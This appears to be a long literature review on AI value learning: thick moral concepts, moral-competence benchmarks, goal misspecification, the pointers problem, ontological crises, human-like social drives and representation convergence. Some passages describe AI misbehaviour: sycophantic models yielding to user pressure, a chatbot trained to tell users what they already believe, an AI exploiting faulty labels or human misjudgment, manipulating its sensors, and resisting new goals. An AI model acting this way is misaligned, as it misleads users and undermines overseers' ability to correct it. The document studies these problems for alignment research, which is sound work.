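A defender of McDowell can answer that learners do pick up a pattern, but an evaluative one. Funny things, for example, mostly have in common that they amuse people, and a creature with no sense of humor wouldn't discover this by studying the jokes alone. If cruelty is like this, the brain does follow a pattern, but any description of that pattern has to include human reactions as well as the acts.

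The two sides predict different results for a network trained only on neutral records of events, such as movements, sounds and injuries, each labelled "cruel" or "not cruel". If cruel acts share a neutral pattern, the network should make fewer and fewer mistakes on unfamiliar kinds of cruelty as it sees more examples. If they share no such pattern, it should do well on acts like those it has seen but keep failing on new kinds until it also learns how people react and why. Testing a language model can't settle the matter, because its training text is full of evaluations by people who take part in the practice, so McDowell could accept that it predicts "cruel" well without giving up his view.

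Some philosophers think a thick concept can have a descriptive part and an evaluative part even if outsiders can't predict its use. Stephan Burton proposed in 1992 that "selfish" means roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". Which instances count depends on the details. Taking a benefit may not be selfish if it could have gone to two other people, but may be if it could have gone to seven. So even if Burton is right that the concept has two parts, an engineer would still have no list of the instances that count.

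In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) see a related weakness in how AI developers represent values. A record of preferences contains what people chose but not why, so someone who puts a career before relationships looks the same whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. Written principles keep more of the meaning, but automated moderators that rely on them can ban members of minorities who are reclaiming slurs. Edelman and colleagues want systems to represent the reasons behind a value so the systems can apply it in new situations. They admit this approach is still mostly theoretical.

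### LaCroix's argument from language

LaCroix (2024) defends a related position with a different argument in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, published in *Philosophical Studies*. He claims that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment. He doesn't think it is sufficient, since people who share a language often fail to share values.

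His evidence comes from humans. Parents have always produced beings of human-level intelligence whom they can't fully control, and they use language to pass on subtle norms. Some cooperation works only if people know how others have behaved, which requires reports of things that happened elsewhere. Research on children also finds that language and the understanding of other minds develop in close connection. From this he moves to an argument about machines with three premises:

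1. Aligning an AI system is a principal-agent problem, the kind that arises when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent).
2. Principal-agent problems are fundamentally about transferring information, not about conflicting values.
3. Language is a uniquely robust and flexible way to transfer information, because people can combine words to be as specific as they like.

He supports the second premise with a result from economics. A principal who has all the agent's information can write a contract that makes the agent do exactly what the principal would have done, even if the agent wants something else. Problems arise when a job applicant hides a lack of skill, when an insured person secretly takes more risks, or when no court can check what happened. But shared values aren't enough. In a game where two players both win if one guesses a number the other has chosen,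 they want the same thing but will probably lose if they can't communicate.

This is also the weakest premise. A contract controls an agent only if someone can enforce it, and LaCroix acknowledges that the economic result comes from an idealized model. People might know exactly what Byrnes's powerful agent wants and still be unable to stop it, in which case the conflict of values would be the whole problem. LaCroix also defines the alignment problem as having two alternative causes, a misaligned objective or a gap in information, which is hard to reconcile with the premise.

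Even if all three premises are true, they don't show that language is necessary for alignment, since the best channel for information need not be the only one. One alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers people's goals from their behavior. LaCroix objects that many different goals would explain the same behavior, and he notes that this is effectively the rule-following problem. But any finite set of sentences also has many possible interpretations, so the objection applies to language as well. Language does let a system ask about a case before acting on it, which supports his fallback claim that language is highly valuable for alignment.

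LaCroix's second argument starts from early AI programs that followed hand-written rules. They broke down because nobody could write a rule for every contingency. Today's systems learn their behavior flexibly, but programmers still fix the objective, and LaCroix thinks objectives need the same flexibility. This is a fair criticism of an agent that learns only how satisfied its user is, because the agent can't work out from a low score what it did wrong, as it might from a sentence of feedback.

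LaCroix doesn't think language models solve the problem. He calls the models' outputs literally meaningless, citing Bender and Koller among others. But he adds that his argument requires only a functional understanding of language. Models that can discuss an instruction and ask what it covers seem to have much of that understanding already, so his pessimism about them doesn't follow from his main claim.

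### Whether text already contains the practice

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) argue in *LLMs grasp morality in concept* that language models have already learned moral concepts such as fairness. They describe fairness as a social object. Children learn it from how people talk and behave, and slightly change it for others through what they later say and do. In their view, fairness consists entirely of this history, much of which is recorded in text. They conclude that a model that captures the relations among words in all that text has the concept in much the way a society does.

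They conclude that a model learns morality before anyone tries to align it. In their view, RLHF removes the many moral systems in the model and leaves the values of the people who did the training. They concede that cultures with strong oral traditions are left out, because little of what their members say reaches the training data.

Besides verdicts, text such as novels, court judgments and advice columns records people correcting one another, as when one person calls a remark cruel and another says it was only honest. So, unlike McDowell's outsider, a language model resembles someone who has read everything the insiders wrote but has never lived among them.

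However, Pock and colleagues make it hard to say when such a model is wrong. They imagine one that does not classify "helping a friend spread fake news" as wrong, and suggest that we might treat this as evidence of a moral system that exists in society, rather than immediately as an error. But if every odd verdict reflects somebody's morality, the model can't make a moral mistake, and if it can't make mistakes, it isn't following a rule.

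Users and raters can correct a model in ways that a fixed body of text can't, but the model has to respond to the corrections in the right way. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) point out that a user and a model can both say "fairness" and mean different things by it. The difference becomes visible if the model gives a reason for revising its view, but stays hidden if it just gives in to pressure. In a small test on contested questions (samples of 198 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 for GPT-4o), both models tended to follow the user's view and scored poorly on principled revision. Giving in to pressure doesn't show that a model has learned a value, just as a pupil who writes 1,002 only because the teacher frowned, and would change it again at the next frown, hasn't learned to add two.

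### Testing moral competence

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Julia Haas and colleagues ask how to tell whether a model has learned more than how to imitate moral talk. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains their distinction between moral performance, giving acceptable answers, and moral competence, giving them for morally appropriate reasons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes three difficulties they raise: a model may be reproducing patterns from its training data instead of reasoning, moral judgments depend on many interacting considerations, and one model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. UAB, co-author Joshua May's university, gives organ transplant allocation as a decision where the distinction would matter.

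*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 that tested models on moral questions. Three quarters of them compared models' verdicts with a supposedly correct answer, although reasonable people disagree about many moral questions. Nearly all used scenarios in which someone had already picked out the facts that mattered. By the survey's count, only one paper gave models a raw stream of information to search for themselves.

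In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested how well models do without this help. They compared six models with members of the public, and about 590 people judged pairs of answers without being told to prefer any moral theory. On 12 published scenarios, every model did at least as well as the public on all five skills tested. The researchers then wrote 12 new scenarios without morally loaded words and buried the important facts among irrelevant ones. Another 586 people judged the answers to these. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's V3 were now worse than the public at identifying what mattered, and the other three models did about as well as the public. Professional philosophers did no better than the public.

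This test comes closer to McDowell's question than most do, because a word like "steal" already contains an evaluation. But the reversal was modest, since the statistical estimates imply that judges would prefer the human answer to Claude's about 59% of the time. The human answers were also the best the researchers had received, and the models date from early 2025 or before.

Lazar, who co-wrote both of those papers, has since helped defend the models' moral reasoning. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reanalyzed MoReBench, a test in which philosophers list what a good analysis of a dilemma should include. Models' free-form answers had typically met only 60–75% of these criteria. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write the list themselves, the lists from three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' content. They also found that 44% of the philosophers'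 criteria were too specific by the test's own standards. After they rewrote the criteria, the average score for free-form answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The models' earlier scores were probably not due to ignorance of moral considerations. The results are less informative about judgment. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters captured 86.2% of the philosophers' content, more than the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, so writing a good list may not be very hard. The rewriting also relied on GPT-5.4 to find and fix faulty criteria and on Gemini 3.1 Pro to review the changes, so language models helped set the standard used to score them. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could write good lists and still miss what matters in a messier situation.

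Some researchers try to evaluate models without relying on anyone's moral verdicts. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes checking whether a model picks out the same morally relevant features after changes that shouldn't matter. Inconsistency would clearly indicate a problem, but consistency is weaker evidence that the model is right, because it could make the same mistake every time, like Wittgenstein's pupil, who is told to keep adding two and writes 1,004 after 1,000.

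Cases on which people disagree are the hardest for any test. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models match human judgments of real-life dilemmas when most people agree, but miss much of the variety in those judgments when people disagree, and rely on a narrower set of values than people do. This is evidence against treating a deployed model as a small copy of society's moral thinking. Pock and colleagues could attribute the narrowing to RLHF. Comparing the same models before and after RLHF would help test that explanation.

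### A learner with no human text

A system trained without human language lacks both the live practice and the written record of it. It could still learn to count or plan a route, because the world or a verifier can correct it. It might form a category that overlaps with "cruel", such as actions after which other agents stop cooperating. But nobody would have corrected its use of that category, and it could not identify which overlaps were accidental.

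Copies of the system could correct one another, and the rule-following argument does not itself require a practice to be human. Fenoglio holds that patterns that settle among interacting models do not count as norms until people treat them as norms. Even without that restriction, the copies would be using a word like "cruel" correctly by their own standards, which might have little to do with what people call cruel.

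The position leaves open the possibility that such a system could learn our values. Children start without any text and learn what "cruel" means by living among people who use the word. But children also react in ways that make correction possible. Wittgenstein compares his pupil to someone who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip toward the wrist, and who wouldn't be helped by clearer pointing.

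A superhuman planner that had taught itself everything else could have the same trouble with "that was cruel". It might conclude that "cruel" referred to the noise the victim made, to being seen, or to losing the speaker's cooperation. People could explain further, but each explanation would use more words that the planner had to learn in the same way.

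## Knowing what people value and caring about it

Even if the planner learned to use "cruel" as reliably as anyone, it would still need a reason to avoid cruel acts. Similarly, the household robot might foresee that people would disapprove of breaking the door and break it anyway.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes describes a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. Someone who watches Ahmed learns that he wants ice cream, that people in the queue get it after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. The onlooker has a reason to join only if they already like ice cream. Understanding Ahmed's mind doesn't change that, since hunters and soldiers also work out what their targets want without coming to share those wants. Most people would feel sorry for Ahmed if he looked sad, but Byrnes attributes this to inborn social drives.

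Language models are a partial exception, because they pick up habits from human text. Byrnes thinks this is why they have mostly seemed nice, and he worries that the effect will weaken as training relies more on reinforcement learning.

### Happy people or videos of happy people

If understanding what people value doesn't make an AI care about it, the concern has to come from the goal that training gives the AI. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong gives an example of how training can leave that goal ambiguous. Designers train an AI on videos of happy people because they want it to make more people happy. Every happy person the AI sees in training is in a video, so the training also fits the goal of making more videos of happy people. The AI could understand happiness perfectly and still pursue that second goal.

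Under Armstrong's remedy, the AI pursues every goal that fits its training, so it doesn't have to choose the right one. Each goal has diminishing returns, so the millionth video is worth much less than the first. The AI might fill the universe with videos, but it would also make people happy.

How much the AI spends on people depends heavily on how fast the returns diminish. Suppose it has fixed resources, and a unit spent on videos achieves a hundred times as much as a unit spent on people. If the AI adds up the square roots of the two results, it does best by spending about 1% of its resources on people. If it adds up the logarithms, it spends half on people, however much more a unit achieves when spent on videos. With n equally weighted goals, adding up the logarithms gives each goal 1/n of the resources.

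Most objections in the comments on Armstrong's proposal were about how large n would be. A detailed model of the world contains an enormous number of goals that fit the same videos, so the share for making people happy could be tiny. One response was that many of these goals are variants of making people happy, and that their combined share is what counts. But this helps only if the variants differ in ways that don't matter to people. If the differences do matter, the number of possible goals grows much faster than the number that would be good for us.

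Another suggestion was to design the AI to treat a smile as evidence of something good, rather than as good in itself. The AI would then favor explanations of its training in which people's mental states produced both the smiles and the reward. But a video player and some files would also explain everything the AI has seen, so its designers would have to build in the preference for explanations that involve minds.

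All of this assumes that R1 is among the goals the AI considers. If it has never come across people, R1 won't be.

### Why watching people is not enough

LaCroix objected to inverse reinforcement learning on the ground that many different goals would explain the same behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone can't settle what someone wants. They describe a person as a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those scores into a policy π, the person's choice in every situation. A pair (p, R) fits the person if

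p(R) = π.

Someone who always chooses tea over coffee may score tea at 1 and coffee at 0 and always pick the higher-scoring option, or score tea at −1 and coffee at 0 and always pick the lower-scoring one. Both descriptions predict tea every time. In general, a perfect maximizer of a reward function R behaves exactly like a perfect minimizer of −R. The person may also have no preferences at all, so that R is 0 everywhere, and have a planner that chooses tea whatever the reward.

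Unlike Wittgenstein's pupil, who had seen too few examples to settle the rule, this learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more examples can't help. If it picks one of the reward functions that fit the person's behavior and maximizes it, the result could be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work for inferring what someone values. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward. Reversing the signs of both adds very little to the program, so a sensible description of someone is about as simple as its exact opposite. They conjecture that treating every mistake as intentional is probably simpler than either, because a sensible description has to include people's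 biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect is apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann's results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right description is the shortest.

Asking people what they want doesn't get around the proof, because saying "I like tea" is an action the minimizer would also perform. People understand one another anyway because they share assumptions, for instance that others are roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that people can't have learned them from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions would let a machine infer the rest. That hope seems reasonable if people build the assumptions in, but a system that developed without people would have no particular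 reason to share them.

Even if we knew that someone was a perfect maximizer, their choices would leave out much of what they care about. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. For example, someone may want a stranger on another continent to be happy but never make a choice that affects the stranger.

### Goals about things in someone else's model

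John Wentworth's 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem* describes an AI that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one of the worlds, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. The pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world about as high as a peaceful one. They rank worlds low when the pictures include news reports of mass graves, so the AI may conclude that the person wants genocides to stay out of the news.

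The AI should aim for what the person values, not for their estimate of how things are going. But Wentworth points out that this is hard to define. Suppose the person wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. Ghosts don't exist, so what the person values doesn't correspond to anything in the world.

He argues that human values are about latent variables, which a model of the world infers instead of observing directly. Our eyes register light, and our brains infer the trees, cars and other people that explain it. We value some of what we infer, such as other people's happiness. To help us, an AI therefore has to know which things in the world, or in its own model, correspond to the things in our models. This is the pointers problem, and part of it is that nobody has a good definition of "correspond".

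An AI that used the person's own model of the world would have the person's mistakes and make worse predictions. If the AI uses a better model, some of what the person values may not appear in that model. Asking people to judge proposed actions instead of pictures has the same problem, since someone from a premodern society might be unable to even think about genetic engineering.

A follow-up essay, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, adds that a perfect model of human judgment wouldn't be enough either. An AI that searched for whatever this model rated highest would find options that look good to people but may not be good. It could use its knowledge of our judgment to find options we'd approve of by mistake.

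### When the model of the world changes

A system can have the same trouble with its own goals. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. It now understands the world better, but its goal is no longer well defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

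Defining the agent's goal in terms of its sensor readings would avoid the crisis, because the readings stay the same whichever model it uses. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the readings are only a proxy for what we want to happen in the world, and the agent might manipulate them. He instead tries to translate the goal from the old model to the new one.

In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it's at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc looks for a map φ that gives, for each position in the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each position in the old one. If U is the old goal, written as a value for each old position, then the new goal is

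U ∘ φ,

which means that a new position is worth the average of the old values, weighted by these probabilities. To find φ, a program adjusts it together with a second map in the opposite direction, until each model can reproduce the other's predictions about movements and sights as closely as possible.

The best map from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and divided the new middle position almost equally between the old second and third positions. The agent would therefore still go to the right-hand end, as we'd expect. If its goal had instead been to stand in the old second position, it would assign a value of 1 to the new second position and about 0.5 to the new middle position.

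De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. The corridor is also an easy case because the agent keeps the same sensors and movements, so seeing the right-hand end means the same thing in both models. This prevents the kind of rearrangement Putnam used in his permutation argument. An agent that moves from a simulated forest into a robot would probably get new sensors and limbs along with its new model of the world.

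If the agent cared about simulated people who reappear unharmed after every restart, a structural match might also pick out the wrong thing, because video game characters behave more like those people than an injured hiker does.

### Whether different minds find the same concepts

Translation would be easier if the two models already shared most of their concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that they will, because a concept's usefulness depends much more on the world than on the learner. Wentworth gives trees as an example. Examining one tree tells us something about other trees, so even an alien trying to predict events on Earth would benefit from the concept of a tree. If the same is true of people and their happiness, a capable AI will learn these concepts by itself, and its designers will only have to find them inside the system and make people's happiness the goal.

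*What Values May an AI Learn?*, from an introductory series on alignment, finds it plausible that trained models converge on human concepts such as trees, but less plausible for love and laughter, which may be harder to learn without the brain circuits that produce them. The essay suggests that kindness, helpfulness and honor are also less natural concepts than they seem to us. Whether trained models do converge on human concepts is an empirical question.

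But even if they do, somebody still has to attach the goal to the right concept. "Happy people" and "videos of happy people" both seem like natural concepts, so the hypothesis doesn't help us choose between R1 and R2.

*What Values May an AI Learn?* describes a similar problem with honesty. A simplified chatbot learns from human ratings and has a model of the conversation, which keeps track of what is true and also of what the user believes. Training could teach it to value statements that match its own beliefs, which would be honesty. It could also teach it to value statements that match the user's beliefs. These goals are about equally simple, but the second predicts the ratings better, because users sometimes mark a true statement as wrong. The chatbot in this example has the concepts needed for honesty, and the ratings still push it toward telling people what they already think. (How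 often real training produces reward-seeking of this kind is a question for experiments.)

In a training world without people, a concept of human happiness wouldn't help a system predict anything, so the system would have no reason to form one. After the system met people, the concept would become useful, and the hypothesis gives some reason to expect the system would learn it quickly. But it might learn about our happiness as a farmer learns about the weather, in order to plan around it, without valuing it for its own sake.

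### How inborn drives might attach to learned concepts

People come to care about one another, so evolution must have produced some way to attach drives to the right concepts. Byrnes has spent years trying to work out how. In his model, one part of the brain, mainly the cortex, learns from scratch everything a person knows. Another part, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn circuits for things like hunger, pain and social drives.

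*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* explains why this arrangement is puzzling. Suppose Rita makes a remark about politics that implies a listener is stupid, and it hurts. Some pattern of activity in the listener's cortex represents the insult. But that pattern depends on what the listener has learned about Rita, politics and grammar, so genes can't specify in advance which patterns should hurt. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, because inborn circuits have to respond to learned concepts that have no labels.

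*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) begins its answer with spiders. The brainstem has a crude detector that triggers fear when something moves like a spider. Other circuits learn which patterns in the cortex tend to be active when this happens. Later, hearing that there's a spider behind the chair is enough to cause fear. In effect, the detector has labeled the concept of a spider without understanding it.

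Byrnes thinks we also have inborn detectors for human faces, voices and ways of walking, which switch on a signal that another person is present. With learning, merely thinking about a person can switch it on too. To work out what the other person feels, the brain uses circuits that learn throughout life which patterns in the cortex go with one's own stress or pleasure. When the signal for another person comes on, the brain stops attending to its own body for a fraction of a second. Any feeling that the cortex represents in that time is one it associates with the other person, and the same circuits can read it. If Zoe seems stressed, the inborn part of the brain gets an indication that there is stress and that it is someone else's.

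A further circuit turns this into motivation. Zoe's apparent pleasure is rewarding and her distress is unpleasant if she counts as a friend, and the reverse is true if she counts as an enemy. The reaction is stronger when the encounter feels important. So the mechanism that detects other people's feelings can lead to spite as well as compassion.

Byrnes is very confident about the detectors and the learning circuits, and fairly confident about the lapse of attention. He calls the compassion and spite circuit speculative and "oversimplified at best". The third version of the preprint, from May 2026, still presents the account as a sketch. The account seems more useful for showing that the problem could have a solution than as a design to copy.

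It does suggest a different kind of reward from the step counters and exam results that Silver and Sutton propose. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that if a reward depends only on visible behavior, a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught. Human drives can also respond to thoughts, so someone may feel ashamed as soon as they imagine a friend discovering a lie, even if the friend never does.

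### What an artificial version would need

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes what engineers would have to build to give an AI such drives, though he would leave out spite. The system needs concepts of human emotions, with labels that its reward function can read, and it has to use these concepts when it notices or thinks about people. Those thoughts must then trigger rewards. To get the labels, he leans toward having the system watch a lot of video of people and then having engineers look inside it for the concepts it has formed.

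Watching videos could make the system sympathetic, but it would have to talk with live people to learn to want approval, because nobody in a video reacts to it. Byrnes thinks it needs both drives. A powerful system with only sympathy might strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin, whereas wanting approval could lead it to respect people's preferences and take pride in being honest. He worries that wanting approval might also lead it to flatter or brainwash people.

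The system could also care about the wrong things. It might be as indifferent to people as most of us are to bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. The labels are also hard to keep accurate. If engineers keep training the system on new labels, it will eventually find situations where the labels are wrong and exploit them. If they stop this training, the system's concepts will keep changing as it learns, and the old labels will lose their original meaning, which is de Blanc's ontological crisis again. Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable.

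Geese give some idea of what could happen to an AI system trained without any people. A gosling becomes attached to a prominent object that it sees 13 to 16 hours after hatching, and follows it around. The object is almost always its mother, but goslings separated from their mothers have attached themselves to boots and boxes. Byrnes suggests that a crude detector selects the object, a learning circuit memorizes its appearance, and the circuit then stops learning. An AI system with a similar circuit might become attached to whatever set off the detector in its training world, and remain attached after it met people.

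Engineers could leave the circuit off until the system meets people. That would prevent the wrong attachment, but the system would still have to learn what human feelings are before it could care about them. By then it might already be a capable planner with its own goals, and it would have a reason to resist new ones.

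## Does text without perception yield human concepts?

Researchers can measure whether a text-only system's concepts resemble ours without first agreeing on what its words refer to. If Harnad is right that concepts start from the senses, we should expect gaps wherever a human concept depends on seeing, touching or moving. Piantadosi and Hill expect a model to learn much more from text, because people used their concepts to write it, but they accept that some perceptual parts may be missing. So both sides can explain a model that does worse on smells than on politics. They disagree more about whether additional text would fill these gaps.

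### Rating four thousand words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had four language models rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales. People had already rated the words in two collections, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. Seven of the scales, such as how good or exciting something is, don't mention a particular sense or movement. Six measure how much people experience a thing through one of the senses, and five measure how much they experience it by moving a part of the body. The models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked them how much humans experience each thing.

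The benchmark was how closely one person's ratings agreed with another's. The table gives the number of scales on which there was no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

| Model | Training data | General scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
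| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Neither text-only model reached the human level on any scale about the senses or movement. That benchmark was probably lenient, because a model's ratings may resemble an average of many people's, and an average tends to agree with any one person better than another individual does.

Xu and colleagues also tested how the scales combine. People may give "pasta" and "roses" similar scores for smell, but they consider pasta much more like noodles once they take taste and appearance into account. On this test, the OpenAI models did only slightly worse on the sensory scales than on the general ones, but much worse on the movement scales. One explanation Xu and colleagues offer is that people seldom write about how their bodies move. If so, part of the gap comes from what people choose to write about rather than from a limit on what text can convey.

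Training on images seemed to help. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely linked to vision in human ratings, such as how easily people can picture something. The strength of that link accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement across the scales, compared with 26% for Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

However, these pairs of models differ in more than whether they were trained on images, and their makers disclose little about the training. Image training is unlikely to explain why GPT-4 was close to the human level on taste while GPT-3.5 was far from it. DeepSeek-V3, a newer text-only model, also performed about as well as GPT-4 in a supplementary test. There is good evidence of a gap in models from 2023, the year of the OpenAI ratings, but weaker evidence that only perception can close it.

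### How a model links a word to a scene

A rating doesn't show how a model connects a word to a situation. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this connection inside small models that they trained from scratch on transcripts of children talking with adults. The transcripts included notes on what was happening, such as a child taking a book. Each word had two unrelated code numbers, one for the notes and one for speech. To the model, "book" in a note and "book" in speech were as different as "book" and "train", so it had to learn that they belong together.

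In one test, the model reads a note that a child asked for a new book, followed by the spoken words "I love this", and has to predict what comes next. The researchers then replace "book" in the note with "toy" or another noun and check how much less the model expects the spoken word "book". They measure this with surprisal,

s = −log P(word | context),

which is high when the model considers a word unlikely. The difference in surprisal between the wrong note and the right one grew during training. At first, how often the two forms of a word had appeared near each other explained much of the difference, but it explained less as training went on.

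Attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, made the link. The link was strongest in layers 7 to 9 of a 12-layer network. Certain heads there carried information from the word in the note to the point where the model was about to predict the spoken one. Switching these heads off late in training raised the average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of random heads gave 4.76. An LSTM, an older type of network that compresses everything it has read into a running summary, didn't learn the link.

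The notes that Wu and colleagues call the "environment" are text that people typed. Harnad would say the model has learned to connect symbols with other symbols, and Wu and colleagues accept that the experiment can be viewed this way. They therefore repeated it with photographs, converted into numbers by a vision network trained only on images. Similar heads formed, although the effect was smaller. That version comes closer to grounding, but its model was no longer learning from text alone.

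### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Perception might also matter less as models improve. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different kinds of data converge on the same statistical model of reality as they grow and learn more tasks. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. Pictures and text would be two sets of shadows cast by the same world. The idea is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it makes a testable prediction about networks' internal vectors.

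They can't compare two networks' vectors number by number, because the twelfth number in one has nothing to do with the twelfth number in the other. Instead, they compare which items each network places close together. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture i, a vision model finds the k nearest pictures, and a language model finds the k captions nearest to the picture's own caption. The score is the share of items on both lists,

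sᵢ = |Nᵢ(image) ∩ Nᵢ(text)| / k,

averaged over all the pictures. With k = 10, a harbor photograph scores 0.2 if two of its ten nearest pictures also have captions among the ten nearest to its own. Two networks that agree completely score 1, and chance is about 0.01.

The best score was 0.16. Language models that were better at predicting text generally scored higher, as the hypothesis predicts. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with a lot left to explain.

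They also give a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Suppose each event in the world produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. Two pictures then occur together exactly as often as the two matching sentences do. A network that learns to tell items that occurred together from random pairs can reach a state in which the similarity of any two items a and b is

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c,

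where c is a constant. Similarity then measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. Since these frequencies are the same for pictures and sentences, the similarities are too.

The proof assumes that every sentence contains all the information in the matching picture, so a camera would have nothing to add. Much of the dispute about perception is over whether that is true. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words may not convey what it's like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that it's hard to draw the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech".

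*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a theorem with a more specific condition: networks trained separately on two kinds of data learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, if their training pairs relate the same states of the world. A text network with 109 million parameters, trained with this result in mind, matched vision better than language models 660 times its size did. Text may therefore contain more visual structure than next-token prediction extracts.

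### Broad categories and fine detail

In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, a vision model and a language model can agree on which items are most alike because there are few to choose from. If the collection contains only three cars, both models will probably group them together. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million. Given a photograph of a car, the vision model could now find cars in the same pose, while the language model found captions about the same make. Their agreement score for the ten nearest items fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

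A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance in a collection that large. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. So the two kinds of network share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions improved the match only up to about 100 to 250 words, which suggests that a lack of detail in the captions isn't the whole problem.

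This may also explain an earlier result. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected the scores for network size. As Koepke and colleagues describe it, most of the evidence for convergence in the overall layout disappeared, while agreement about near neighbors survived. But in a small collection, even near neighbors are only broadly alike.

Koepke and colleagues also found that newer language models no longer followed the upward trend. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (November 2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found the trend again by using cleaner and more informative captions. Across 21 language models, the match with vision correlated at 0.66 with scores on a broad knowledge test, and at 0.59 after they cut the captions to a tenth of their length. It did not correlate significantly with mathematics scores. The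 match was above 0.3 for the best pairs of a vision model and a language model, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. These tests again used 1,024 pictures, so they support the trend for broad categories but don't show that the details converge.

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that larger models won't remove the mismatch, because it comes from the data. Two photographs of small birds on branches can have almost identical captions and look nothing alike. Text and vision models also differ on analogies. In text models, the step from "king" to "queen" resembles the step from "man" to "woman". Gideoni and colleagues collected pictures for 15,455 such analogies. Every text model ranked the right answer among its top ten more than 75% of the time, while every vision model did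 so less than 45% of the time. Some of this gap is to be expected, since the test includes countries and their capitals, and a photograph of Paris doesn't show that it is the capital of France.

The mismatch has practical effects. Gideoni and colleagues joined a vision network to a language model using paired pictures and text. If a concept was missing from those pairs, the combined model failed to recognize it, even though both parts had already learned it.

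### Matching words to pictures without a dictionary

If two networks organize the world similarly enough, it should be possible to translate between them without examples of matching items. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for text, using vectors that two models had produced from different passages. Their program learned translations that preserve the distances between items, return to the starting point after a round trip, and resemble the second model's own vectors. Depending on the models, 82% to 100% of the translated vectors were closest to the right passage out of 8,192. Translation into CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, was much less reliable, with 0% to 35% correct.

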